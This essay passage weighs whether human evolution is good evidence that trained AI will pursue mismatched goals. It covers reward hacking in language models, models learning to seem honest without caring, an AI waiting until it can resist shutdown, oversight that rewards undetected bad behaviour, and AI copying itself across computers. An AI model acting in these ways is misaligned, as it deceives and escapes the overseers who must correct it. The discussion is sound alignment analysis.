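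More reinforcement learning alone may not correct reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that it did not do so for language models in simple grid worlds designed for safety research. The paper attributes the problem to a capable model optimising an imperfect measure, which more training on the same measure will not fix.

*Alignment via Generalization* argues that the quality of the measure matters more as models improve, because they can exploit subtler gaps between the measure and the intended goal. A capable model might write fast code that passes every test but fails on an untested input. The paper recommends judging models on measures not used in training, as well as on new examples. Some tasks, such as proving a precisely stated theorem, have no such gap because a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

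## The objection that evolution is a poor model of gradient-based training

Experiments on AI agents show that gradient descent can produce a system that pursues something correlated with the intended goal rather than the goal itself, but they do not show how often this will happen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be the normal result, partly because of the argument's fifth premise, that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way. Critics of this premise think the two processes differ in the respects that matter.

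### Two equations

In 1976 the American biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait, such as height. For a single trait, *Δz̄ = G × β*, where:

- Δz̄ is the change in the population's average over one generation.
- G is the additive genetic variance, roughly the part of the variation in the trait that parents reliably pass on.
- β is the selection gradient, which *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines as the slope of the logarithm of average fitness against the average trait.

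Gradient descent changes a network's parameters by *Δθ = −η × ∇L*, where θ is the parameters, L is the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. The update has a minus sign because training lowers the error, whereas selection raises fitness.

For example, if G were 0.5 and β were 0.2, the average trait would rise by 0.1 in a generation. In both equations, the change is a slope multiplied by a factor that sets the size of the step. Neither process involves foresight or a written goal. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent" in *Direct From Darwin* (2026).

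For several traits at once, G is a table that also shows how far the traits are inherited together. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Selection favours more of the first, with a gradient of 0.5, and slightly less of the second, with a gradient of −0.2. The first trait changes by 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.34. The second changes by 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.20, so it rises even though selection favours less of it. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, describes G as deflecting a population from the direction in which its fitness would rise fastest. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, notes that the equation holds only under simplifying conditions.

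Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for every parameter, while Adam, a popular variant, adjusts the step for each one. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits these methods and natural selection into one formula, in which a table of multipliers scales the steps. The main difference he sees is that engineers choose the multipliers, whereas in evolution they come from whatever variation a population happens to have.

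This supports the fifth premise, but the formula is too general to settle the dispute. Frank derives it from a general bookkeeping identity for change, and it also fits Newton's method and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities. A brain that learns by small corrections would probably fit it too. Grimmer claims more specifically that common training methods faithfully simulate evolution, but only in a population that reproduces asexually and only when a particular kind of random noise is added to the training. Humans reproduce sexually, which breaks up combinations of genes in every generation.

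The equations also don't settle which part of an animal corresponds to which part of an AI, and most of the disagreement is over this question. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) pairs the genes with a network's parameters and the animal's traits with the changing states of the network's artificial neurons. Many critics of the AI argument instead pair the genes with what engineers fix before training, such as the network's layout and the reward, and pair the brain's connections with the parameters.

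### A genome and 405 billion parameters

Human DNA contains about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, they fill 810 gigabytes, about 1,080 times as much. Engineers can often round parameters to half a byte with little loss of performance, which would reduce the ratio to 270. However, a good deal of the genome is repetitive and much of the rest has nothing to do with the brain, and excluding that DNA would raise the ratio.

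An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. That is too little to list what a person will think or want, so the genome can only influence how the brain grows, how it learns and what it finds rewarding.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI start-up Mechanize, base much of their case against Yudkowsky and Soares on this difference in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network. The resulting network might well have unexpected quirks, but these would reveal little about a network that engineers train directly on data they have chosen. Another critic, writing on LessWrong in 2026, adds that an AI company would face evolution's task only if it chose a network's layout and training settings and then hoped that every network trained that way would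 want the right thing, which no company does.

The size of the genome therefore weakens the middle conclusion, that developers should expect training to produce correlates of its objective, because developers do not face the task at which evolution failed. It does not affect the weak conclusion, that such a mismatch can happen. The limit on what a genome can encode is also not absolute, since people's pursuit of status suggests that a genome can sometimes produce a fairly abstract long-term goal.

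Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but argue that it makes matters worse. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve this. The genome was too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, but a large network can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it could learn to appear honest in each kind of conversation without caring about honesty.

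Some evidence fits this. Models that learned to exploit a loophole when the prompt mentioned it mostly stopped when the prompt did not, which shows that networks can learn behaviour that depends on context. But a network with more capacity can also store the intended behaviour for more contexts. A small genome does not guarantee kindness, and the supplement itself mentions that lions kill other lions' cubs. The reply also no longer relies on the analogy it is meant to defend. If the danger comes from what gradient descent does with so much capacity, the evidence has to come from networks, because no animal was built that way.

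The supplement offers a "wild guess" at another difference, that Llama 3.1 405B is mostly a vast collection of fairly shallow patterns. The model has 126 layers with about four steps in each, so it can do at most about 500 sequential steps of computation before it produces the next piece of text. If the guess is right, the model resembles a human planner less than the analogy requires. Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning can take many more steps, and by August 2025 the supplement described recent systems as less shallow than those of 2024.

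### How much correction each process gives

Fitness is a sparse signal. A person may make millions of choices in a lifetime, but selection acts only on how many copies of each gene that life added, with nothing to indicate which choices mattered. A language model trained to predict a 1,000-word text receives about 1,000 separate corrections, which adjust every parameter that contributed to an error.

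Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue about this objection. Simplicia, the optimist, argues that evolution selects only for gene copies, so the drives it produces depend on accidents of the ancestral environment, whereas developers can supply as much correction as they like and control the training conditions in detail. She cites a network that learned a real procedure for modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, after being trained on such problems. Doomimir, the pessimist, accepts the example but denies that it is evidence about what goals a more capable system will have.

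Animal breeding lies between evolution and gradient-based training, because people choose the criterion but still have to work through genes. Simplicia points to loyal dogs and meaty livestock as successes. Doomimir answers with two failures. When experimenters selected insects for small groups, the insects began to eat larvae. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. A hen can come first in her coop by laying more eggs or by making the others lay fewer, and the breeders' measure did not distinguish between them.

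Simplicia replies that these results surprise only breeders who haven't thought carefully about what the selection rewards. She is probably right about the hens, though her point is easier to see in hindsight. The breeders knew what they wanted and could inspect every generation, yet they still got a correlate of it instead. Breeding therefore supports the weak conclusion even when people control the selection, but it also shows that better measures can correct the problem.

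Simplicia's case is strongest for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Doomimir objects that developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for whatever people rate highly. Simplicia answers that this stage makes small adjustments to a system that already copies human ways of solving problems, often with a penalty for departing from the original model. That described the chatbots of 2023 well, but since late 2024 developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and programming. An agent that gets only a single pass or fail after hours of work receives a signal almost as sparse as fitness, and reward hacking appears most often in this kind of training. A penalty still seems to help. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing departures from a reference character nearly eliminated the cheating.

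### Learning within a lifetime

The AI researcher Quintin Pope proposes a single person's learning as a better comparison for gradient-based training than evolution. Learning in a brain and gradient descent both change the network that produces behaviour, while natural selection changes only the instructions for building it. Evolution shaped people's learning machinery and what their brains find rewarding. In Pope's view, once we know these things and a person's experiences, knowing what evolution selected for doesn't help predict what that person will value.

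Human evolution is also a single case, whereas researchers can observe billions of people learning, though all of them start with similar inborn drives. Pope once suggested giving human learning about 60% of the weight in forecasts of AI values and human evolution about 4%, with the rest going to other evidence. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they love, so human learning does not show that people end up wanting whatever their brains reward. Pope argues that the relationship between people's values and the reward that helped to form them is still fairly regular. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, is unlikely to want a future without them, however much power that person gains. Barnett and colleagues give the similar example of a child raised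 where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, who will very probably come to think so too.

The example of the child has a weakness, because children are born with drives. If Byrnes is right, these include a wish for the approval of people they admire, which would help explain why they adopt the morals around them. A network starts with random parameters and has no such wish unless training creates one. The result of an upbringing may be predictable partly because evolution prepared children to learn from it.

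Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also disputes the usual account that humans are an example of distribution shift, trained by evolution in the ancestral environment and now behaving differently in a new one. Pope argues that modern people never lived in the ancestral environment and learned in the modern one from birth, so ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs on different data.

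This is a good description of tastes that people acquire while growing up, such as which careers they admire. It is less convincing for sweetness, because the liking is largely inborn and adults can enjoy sucralose the first time they taste it. The women who first took the pill in 1960 had also grown up without it, and they used it to pursue wishes they already had, which is much closer to the usual account. Pope could reply that people keep learning throughout their lives, but that learning did not bring their wishes back towards fitness.

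In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds Pope's view no more reassuring than the one it replaces. He argues that if a system's aims depend on its learning process and data, they will depend on the details of each training run, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems. Pope was baffled by this, since he could not see where else a system's aims would come from. If aims depend closely on training, people who understand its effects can control them, but people who don't may get unwelcome surprises.

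The comparison with upbringing mainly weakens the middle conclusion, because it replaces a near-total mismatch with a partial and fairly predictable one. It does less to weaken the strong conclusion, because Soares expects even an AI that shared some human values to produce a poor future if it had enough power, and no person has ever had that kind of power.

### Whether the goal was there to be learned

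No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so Pope argues that evolution could not have made people want it. Selection can favour a trait only if individuals differ in it, and people could not differ in how much they wanted something none of them could think of. In Lande's equation, G for this trait was zero, so selection would not have changed it however strongly fitness favoured it. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, makes a similar point about learning. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, it cannot strengthen a thought that a person never has.

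Hubinger and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 2019. Early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA to want fitness as such, because nothing they saw or heard could have taught them about DNA. An inborn liking for food can be much simpler, since the senses provide most of the information about food.

Language models, by contrast, have already learned from human writing to discuss honesty, consent and harm in detail by the time developers begin to reward helpful answers. The intended goal, or something near it, is therefore available for reward to strengthen, so one of the best explanations of why evolution failed does not apply to them. Soares's observation that people learned about fitness and did not adopt it as a goal is also weaker evidence about language models, because people learned about fitness after their drives had formed, and nothing in their brains rewarded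 them for pursuing it.

But a system can have a concept of something without wanting it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. It compares a language model to a person shut in a box who has to predict conversations between aliens. That person could become very good at describing alien friendship without feeling it.

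Training can also strengthen a concept similar to the intended one. A model that understands honesty also understands what a human rater would accept as honest, and a reward based on ratings will often strengthen either concept. Some values are hard even for people to specify. One reader asked Pope how developers would teach an AI to care about doing right when philosophers disagree about what that means.

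Doomimir and Simplicia disagree most about how closely an AI's goals must match the intended ones. Doomimir supposes that a good future requires getting 100 bits of those goals right, which a random choice would achieve about once in 10³⁰ attempts. He doubts that training on examples will get close enough, and compares it to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays from the surviving ones. Simplicia wonders how much would be lost if someone reconstructed a plausible approximation. Having the concept available makes a large difference if an approximation is good enough, but otherwise a model that wants something very close to the intended goal could still be disastrous.

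Even the goal that evolution supposedly had is easy to misstate. The critic from 2026 argues that fitness is about inherited traits, not the number of DNA molecules. A cell could easily carry extra copies of its genome, but this would not give the animal more descendants. Soares imagines children with silicon bodies and no genomes to show how little people care about their genes. On the critic's reading, parents whose children inherited their traits in some other material would still have reproduced in the sense that matters. Biologists who define fitness by the share of particular gene variants would disagree, so the example shows less than Soares intended.

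### Watching, testing and retraining

Pope's other main argument is that learning is much faster than natural selection. He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person in the time natural selection makes roughly one. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans began to pass on knowledge through culture. If even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would change about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

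On this account, human abilities outran selection because evolution had put almost all of its resources into learners that it then discarded. Developers have no reason to copy this arrangement. Pope mentions a training method whose inner learning process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer one, not billions of times as much, and later work found that most of the inner process was unnecessary. He compares evolution to a carmaker that fits landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers learn nothing about their own engines when its cars explode.

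Some of Pope's history is too simple. Other animals also pass on learned habits, such as birdsong. He offers no data for his claim that evolution changed the human brain very little after culture took off, and selection certainly continued, as the spread of adult milk digestion shows. Still, correcting these details would not remove a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Mowshowitz argues that the gap need not be nearly that large, because a learner only has to outpace its supervisor in the respects that matter. He also thinks fitness did supervise culture. Celibate religious orders, for example, stayed small because they had no children to fill their ranks. This check worked better when customs changed slowly compared with a human lifetime, but now they can change within a few years.

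This is a fair warning about AI, but it depends on how people use AI systems. Developers, unlike natural selection, can choose how often to check and retrain a model. They also have a more precise tool in gradient descent, which Pope calls a white-box method, meaning that it has access to the network's internal numbers and can calculate how each one affects the error. He argues that this gives better control than a method that uses only results, even when nobody understands how the network works. Frequent checks would stop helping if, between checks, a system learned on its own faster than people could examine what it had learned.

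The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 may take thousands of written reasoning steps between two updates. This led readers of Pope's essay to ask again whether evolution's two-level arrangement had returned. Training still differs from evolution in two ways. It can reward or penalise what the model writes along the way, and the model starts each task with everything it has already learned, whereas a baby starts without its parents' knowledge.

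It is harder to know whether tests on today's models predict how future systems will behave. Pope pairs eight techniques for controlling models' behaviour with eleven recent advances in their abilities, and he expects none of the 88 pairs to conflict badly. Mowshowitz replies that this assumes the conclusion, since the worry is that the techniques will fail at levels of ability that nobody has tested. Barnett and colleagues think there will be many intermediate levels. They point out that Microsoft is difficult to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage while developers find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think a gradual approach would help little, because an AI that wanted to resist would wait until it could succeed.

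Developers' oversight mostly weakens the strong conclusion, which requires that nobody corrects the mistaken goals in time. It does not stop a mismatch from arising, but it makes a lasting one less likely. How much less depends on how easily developers can detect the mismatch, and detecting it in CoinRun required moving the coin. Oversight can also act as a selection pressure, because developers who retrain a model each time they notice bad behaviour reward both good behaviour and bad behaviour they fail to notice. Doomimir has this in mind when he dismisses a well-behaved model as one optimised for "seeming-good-to-you".

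### What the analogy is still worth as evidence

Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about whether a flawed analogy can count as evidence. Mowshowitz argues that if humans had gained their abilities slowly and consciously worked to spread their genes, everyone would have found this encouraging about AI, so the fact that the opposite happened should be at least somewhat discouraging. Pope answers that, on his understanding of evolution, such a world is almost impossible. If humans would have turned out this way whichever general theory of optimisation is true, we cannot learn from their example which one is right.

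Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the theory that optimisation usually produces capable agents with the wrong goals. Suppose also that the human case was certain to happen if the theory is true, but had only a 5% chance if it is false. Seeing the human case would then raise the probability of the theory from 20% to 83%. If the human case had an 80% chance with the theory false, the probability would rise only to 24%. If it was certain either way because of features peculiar to evolution, the probability would stay at 20%.

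The small genome, the sparse signal and the missing concept all make it more likely that evolution would have failed even if other training methods usually succeed. They move the estimate close to Pope's end of the range, but "no evidence" is still too strong, because nobody understands either process well enough to be certain that evolution was bound to fail with humans.

The 2026 critic accepts only the weak conclusion and thinks the analogy was more useful twenty years ago. AI researchers now have trained systems to study, and the critic considers even poor evidence about them more useful than a comparison with hominids. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about a coming war might estimate its casualties from the average of past wars, but would hardly rely on that average once reports arrived from the front. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment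 spends over 1,400 words on the fictional chatbot Mink and presents almost no research on real models. They also argue that the real misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares list elsewhere, such as chatbots flattering users or cheating on coding tasks, is recognisably human and so does not fit a theory of alien drives.

Defenders have two good answers. The first is that the basic argument does not depend on evolution, because you cannot tell from a network's low training error how it achieves that error or what it will do elsewhere. The second is that some failures may appear only in systems more capable than today's, so experiments on current models cannot rule them out. An AI also does not need alien motives to be dangerous, since a very powerful person with ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous too.

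The first answer makes the analogy largely unnecessary for the weak conclusion, because the CoinRun agent now supports that conclusion without help from biology. For the middle conclusion, trained systems are better evidence than evolution, and they give a mixed picture in which mismatches are common enough to worry about but often respond to changes in training. The strong conclusion is about agents that far outgrow the process that made them, and humans are still the only example. That explains why people still use the comparison despite so much criticism. But the differences described here are also greatest in that case, since natural selection had no mechanism for detecting what humans were doing or starting over.

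## The objection that human drives mostly carried over

Some critics accept that technology has separated human drives from fitness but deny that the same will happen with AI. Others dispute that human drives have failed. They point out that people still eat, fall in love, compete for respect and raise children, and they argue that a population of more than eight billion does not look like failure. If they are right, humans may be an example of goals surviving a huge increase in ability. That depends on what counts as success, which these critics define differently from one another.

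### Counting people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell, a contributor to LessWrong, counts copies of human genes, in practice by counting people. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score of over 10,000.

He cites no ape numbers, but rough estimates support his claim. There are about 8.3 billion people, compared with around 300,000 western gorillas, perhaps 20,000 bonobos and fewer than 800 Tapanuli orangutans. Humans therefore outnumber these species about 28,000, 400,000 and 10 million times over. Part of the gap exists because people destroyed the apes' forests. By a common estimate there were a million or more chimpanzees in 1900, and today's human population is slightly under four orders of magnitude larger than that.

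The change in weight is similar. According to Do the Math's *Cerebral Disconnect* (2026), wild land mammals weighed 50,000 kg per human before agriculture and weigh 2.5 kg per human now. If an average person weighs 50 kg, the combined weight of humans has gone from a thousandth of that of wild land mammals to 20 times as much.

Cannell sets this against the outcome that pessimists fear from AI, which is human extinction, or a score of zero. The equivalent disaster for natural selection would have been a species that became so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out. He argues that if this happened often, we might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants. One reader replied that there may be no ruins because intelligence is so rare that humans are the first case. If so, the record can't show how such cases usually end.

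The number of people alive is also a poor guide to what people now want, because it mostly reflects past births and falling death rates. Suppose the worldwide fertility rate settled at 1.5 births per woman, when replacement requires 2.2. Each generation would be about 68% as large as the last, and losing a 10,000-fold lead would take about 24 generations, or 700 years. For most of that time, humans would still look very successful by head count.

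A large population may not depend on what its members want. Another reader of Cannell's post, who prefers total body weight as the measure, notes that cattle outweigh humans in total because people breed them for food.

### Gene A and gene B

The LessWrong user TekhneMakre objected to Cannell's measure because fitness is relative, so a gene can spread while the population shrinks. The two debated this under Cannell's post and then in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023).

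TekhneMakre's example uses two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, but each copy of A makes every member reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than others, but each copy of B makes every member reproduce slightly more.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each animal has one parent and inherits that parent's version of the gene. Without either gene, an animal leaves one offspring on average. Carriers of A leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but if a share *p* of the population carries A, every animal's number of offspring also falls by a fraction 0.2*p*.

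In a population of 1,000 animals, 100 carry A, so *p* is 0.1. Non-carriers leave 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98 offspring each, and carriers leave 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078. The next generation has about 108 carriers and 882 non-carriers. The population has fallen to 990, but A's share has risen from 10% to 10.9%. The harm falls on everyone equally, so it doesn't affect the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which grows by 10% in every generation.

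For gene B the signs are reversed. Its carriers leave 10% fewer offspring than non-carriers, while everyone's offspring rise by a fraction 0.2*p*.

| Generation | Share carrying A | Average offspring | Share carrying B | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.99 | 10% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.98 | 3.7% | 1.00 |
| 25 | 55% | 0.94 | 0.8% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 93% | 0.89 | 0.06% | 1.00 |

Once every animal has A, each leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring, and the species shrinks by 12% per generation. If every animal had B, each would leave 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the species would grow by 8%. Selection still spreads A and eliminates B. Someone who judged evolution by population size would have expected the opposite.

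Evolution textbooks describe a milder natural case. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant is a tree, energy that used to go into fruit goes into wood, and each plant leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

Cannell answered that species compete too. A gene that ruins its species disappears with it, and animals have evolved many defences against genes that copy themselves at the body's expense. TekhneMakre accepts that selection between species exists but thinks it did very little to shape humans. That seems right, because genes within a population compete every generation, while species replace one another far more rarely.

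Relative frequency, however, cannot measure the success of humanity as a whole, because the shares of a gene's rival versions always add up to 100%, whether there are eight thousand people or eight billion. It can measure only whether particular people do what they could to raise the share of their own genes. TekhneMakre applies it this way and finds that most people fall far short, often knowingly. Hardly any men donate sperm, for example.

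Cannell considers this irrelevant because in many species most individuals never reproduce, and dying young has the same effect under selection as choosing not to breed. He is right about selection, but the argument about AI concerns what an agent tries to do. A male elephant seal that leaves no young has usually fought for a mate and lost, whereas a childless man who has never thought of visiting a sperm bank has not tried.

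### Counting persistence

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, uses a broader measure. She takes natural selection in its widest sense to favour whatever tends to exist, including ideas that stay in people's minds and rocks that have settled at the bottom of mountains. Genes are an especially neat example. By this measure, it matters little that people do not have fifty children each. Humanity has a fair chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, which few things could ever do. Grace finds this astonishing for creatures driven by crude urges, though she also sees a large risk that humanity will destroy itself.

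Critics replied that she had changed the goal until humans met it. Persistence is so broad a measure that even a burnt-out universe would satisfy it.

Surviving is also useful for almost any goal. Someone who wants to compose symphonies, cure diseases or spread a religion has to stay alive first, and would benefit from more resources. AI researchers call such aims instrumentally convergent, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt them. Humans would therefore try to survive whether or not selection had given them a lasting wish to do what it favoured, so their efforts to survive are weak evidence either way. Persistence would also be little comfort in an AI, because a system could persist by copying itself across the world's computers and ignoring its developers.

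TekhneMakre makes a similar point about the head count. People build technology for many reasons, and for now the power it gives them has also let more of their children live. To find out what people want for its own sake, we have to look at what they do when they no longer need something as a means to something else.

Cannell objects that "for now" assumes a future that has not happened, and that only the past counts as evidence. His rule is fair, but it excludes Grace's hopes for the galaxy as well as TekhneMakre's expectation that people will one day give up DNA. It still allows evidence about what people want today. TekhneMakre, for one, would be revolted by a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre, and hopes to help end the era in which DNA spreads by copying itself.

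One reader noticed a deeper problem with judging future outcomes. The history of life is equally consistent with selection for copies of DNA molecules and with selection for copies of the same information in any material, or even in a computer simulation. If people someday moved their minds into computers, the result could be a total failure by the first standard and a great success by another, and nothing so far shows which standard is correct. The CoinRun agent faced the same ambiguity when the coin was always next to the wall, but here it affects the people judging the outcome.

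### Counting the drives themselves

Kaj Sotala, another writer on LessWrong, rejects these measures' assumption that evolution had one goal against which to score people. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours a trait at a given time.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, each with two copies of a colour gene, and 120 of these copies are the light version and 80 the dark. He breeds all of the palest moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies, there are now 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, so the light version's share has risen from 60% to 67.5%. The light version has a fitness of 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and the dark version 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths and was never aiming for these figures, though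 they measure how strongly he is selecting.

Selection works the same way when birds do the selecting. In England, factory soot darkened the surfaces where peppered moths rested, so birds spotted the pale ones more easily and dark moths spread. When the air became cleaner, the change reversed. Sotala concludes that we should expect people to want the various things selection favoured wanting, such as sex, children, friends, stories and the feeling of being good at something, rather than fitness itself, which selection never favoured wanting. People still want those things.

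But the breeder's choice of colour determines which moths are fit, whereas with the birds, the colour that helps a moth survive depends on the soot. Through both changes, selection favoured whichever moths survived and bred. Fitness therefore describes what selection favours over time better than any one colour does, even though no moth ever wanted fitness.

Sotala also doubts that contraception broke an old connection. Some foraging peoples limited their families by letting newborns die, and children have always been more welcome where they could do useful work, such as on farms. In his view, people have always weighed children against other things, and modern life has only changed how much each counts. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78% had or wanted them.

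A critic answered that letting a newborn die is a very poor substitute for contraception, since the mother has already gone through the pregnancy. The size of the recent fall in births is also a problem for Sotala's argument. If a band of 1,000 foragers had as few births as South Korea has now, 0.8 per woman, it would shrink to about six people in five generations, even with modern child survival. Our ancestors' inherited way of weighing children against other things cannot have regularly led to so few births.

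The main reply to Sotala is that lasting drives are what we would expect under the argument from evolution, in which the old desires stayed the same while their effects changed.

Sotala accepted much of this. He agreed that an agent's behaviour may move away from its original effect by some unknown amount when conditions change, but he rejected the claim that the human record gives strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable. An ancient warrior would find our offices dull, but he would understand our grief, our love of glory and our wish to get rid of smallpox.

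One of Sotala's critics accepted that the motives were old but found this less reassuring than it seemed. Blinking leaves little room for invention, whereas curiosity and the fear of death can lead to rockets and vaccines that no ancestor could have imagined. Sotala replied that people would generally be pleased if an AI's drives extended to new situations in that way. That is true if the drives are the right ones, but a system with a strange drive would also find new ways to satisfy it.

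### Dynomight's scorecard

Dynomight tried to score how well human drives have lasted. The list of drives comes from a 2010 revision of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs by the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues, who based it on how human motives relate to reproduction. A 10 means people pursue something as strongly as they did in the ancestral environment, and a 0 means they ignore it.

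| Drive | Score out of 10 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 | People avoid starving and freezing, but many eat badly |
| Safety from violence and accidents | 9 | People fear injury but do too little about risks such as traffic |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends, and television is a substitute |
| Status | 10 | No sign of lost interest |
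| Finding a mate | 8 | Still a very strong interest, despite technological substitutes |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has fallen since the 1980s, but the ancestral rate is uncertain |
| Parenting | 7 | People go to great lengths to have children, but have fewer |

The average is 57.5 ÷ 7, or about 8.2. Dynomight says the numbers are made up and other people's will differ, but thinks the general conclusion would hold.

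The conclusion depends partly on how the scores are combined. Averaging lets a strong interest in status make up for a weak interest in parenting. If leaving descendants required all seven drives to work together, it would make more sense to multiply the scores as fractions, which gives 0.23 instead of the average of 0.82. Neither method is clearly right, but the choice between them changes the result more than adjusting any one score by a point or two.

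The scores also measure how hard people pursue each drive, not what the pursuit leads to. A devoted couple who use contraception would get the highest score for keeping a mate, even if they never had children. Any such list of drives comes from studying people alive now, so it might omit a drive that had already disappeared.

Dynomight argues that lasting drives are good news even though evolution never selected for them as ends in themselves. Selection for fitness happened to make people avoid rotten smells, and selection specifically for that avoidance would presumably have worked at least as well. When people do not pursue some useful sub-goal, this may only mean that it never mattered much to fitness. The reasoning is sensible for any single drive, but the test is lenient, because successes count in evolution's favour while failures can be excused.

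Dynomight therefore concludes that evolution aligned people remarkably well with the sub-goals, but that the sub-goals were a bad way of dividing up fitness. People can do well on all seven and still have no wish to donate eggs or sperm, which is the most effective way to spread their genes.

### What the developer's wishes correspond to

Suppose a company wants an AI that cares about people. Whether the human example is encouraging depends on whether that goal is more like genetic fitness or parental love. Most people who know about fitness ignore it, but parents still love their children after thousands of years of new technology.

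Sotala thinks that training an AI to care about human values is much more like selecting humans to care for their offspring than like selecting them for fitness. An AI might be more reliable than a parent, since selection gave people many competing desires, while developers could train for one. Steven Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats people's inborn social and moral drives as a possible model for AI, on the grounds that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. He says that writing code to produce such motives is an unsolved problem.

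The difficulty with this comparison is that natural selection acted directly only on the number of surviving descendants, and parental love was one of the results. Developers also have to work on something they can measure, such as users' ratings or test results. TekhneMakre therefore compares fitness to the criteria people use from day to day to decide which version of a system to keep. They keep what looks impressive and useful, and patch what goes noticeably wrong. With unlimited time for patching, the result might come to match what they really want, but a very capable system could arrive long before then.

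This seems the closest match, because fitness and these criteria both decide which versions survive. It also undermines Sotala's hope that developers could train for only one thing, since a critic of his pointed out that training cannot favour the intended goal over others that produce the same results.

Human drives have mostly lasted as people's surroundings and abilities changed, but selection for genetic fitness mostly did not make people want genetic fitness. Sotala and Dynomight have good evidence that drives last. A developer also needs training to produce the right drive, because a wrong drive that lasted would be a problem.

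Dynomight also doubts that human drives last on their own. Many people want children partly because their parents raised them to value family life, so culture preserves part of the original goal of reproducing. AI systems that exchanged messages might develop their own culture, and the messages that spread best would be those that encouraged the systems to copy themselves, whatever their developers had trained them to want.

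### Whether partial transfer would be enough

Whether "mostly" is good enough may depend on the standard for success. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares expected little good from an AI that cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness. Cannell sets a much lower standard, counting any outcome as a success if it is not extinction or something close to it. When another participant guessed that humanity would achieve about 1% of what evolution could have got from it, Cannell did not see this as a failure. He argues that a man with $100 billion has not failed at getting rich just because the most anyone could own is $100 trillion. He adds that pessimists claim AI will kill everyone, not that it will keep people from more than 1% of the best possible future.

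If an AI cares only partly about people, whether they get anything depends on how it trades off its concerns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it divides 100 units of resources between human welfare (weighted 5%) and some other purpose (weighted 95%). If each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last, it does best by spending all 100 on the other purpose. If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, following a logarithm, it does best by giving people 5 units, which could be far more than they have now if the resources are a galaxy's. Human drives mostly work the second way. Hunger fades after a meal, and people who care a great deal about their careers still make room for a child or two. An AI's drives would not necessarily work this way.

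Cannell also thinks the number of agents matters. A reader asked whether he would count it as a success if a single superintelligent AI cared about human welfare as much as a random person cares about having as many descendants as possible. He would not, because he considers the risk far too high. He imagines a medieval person seizing the world by magic and gives a 50 to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness. But he expects power to be spread among many AI systems, whose separate oddities would cancel out.

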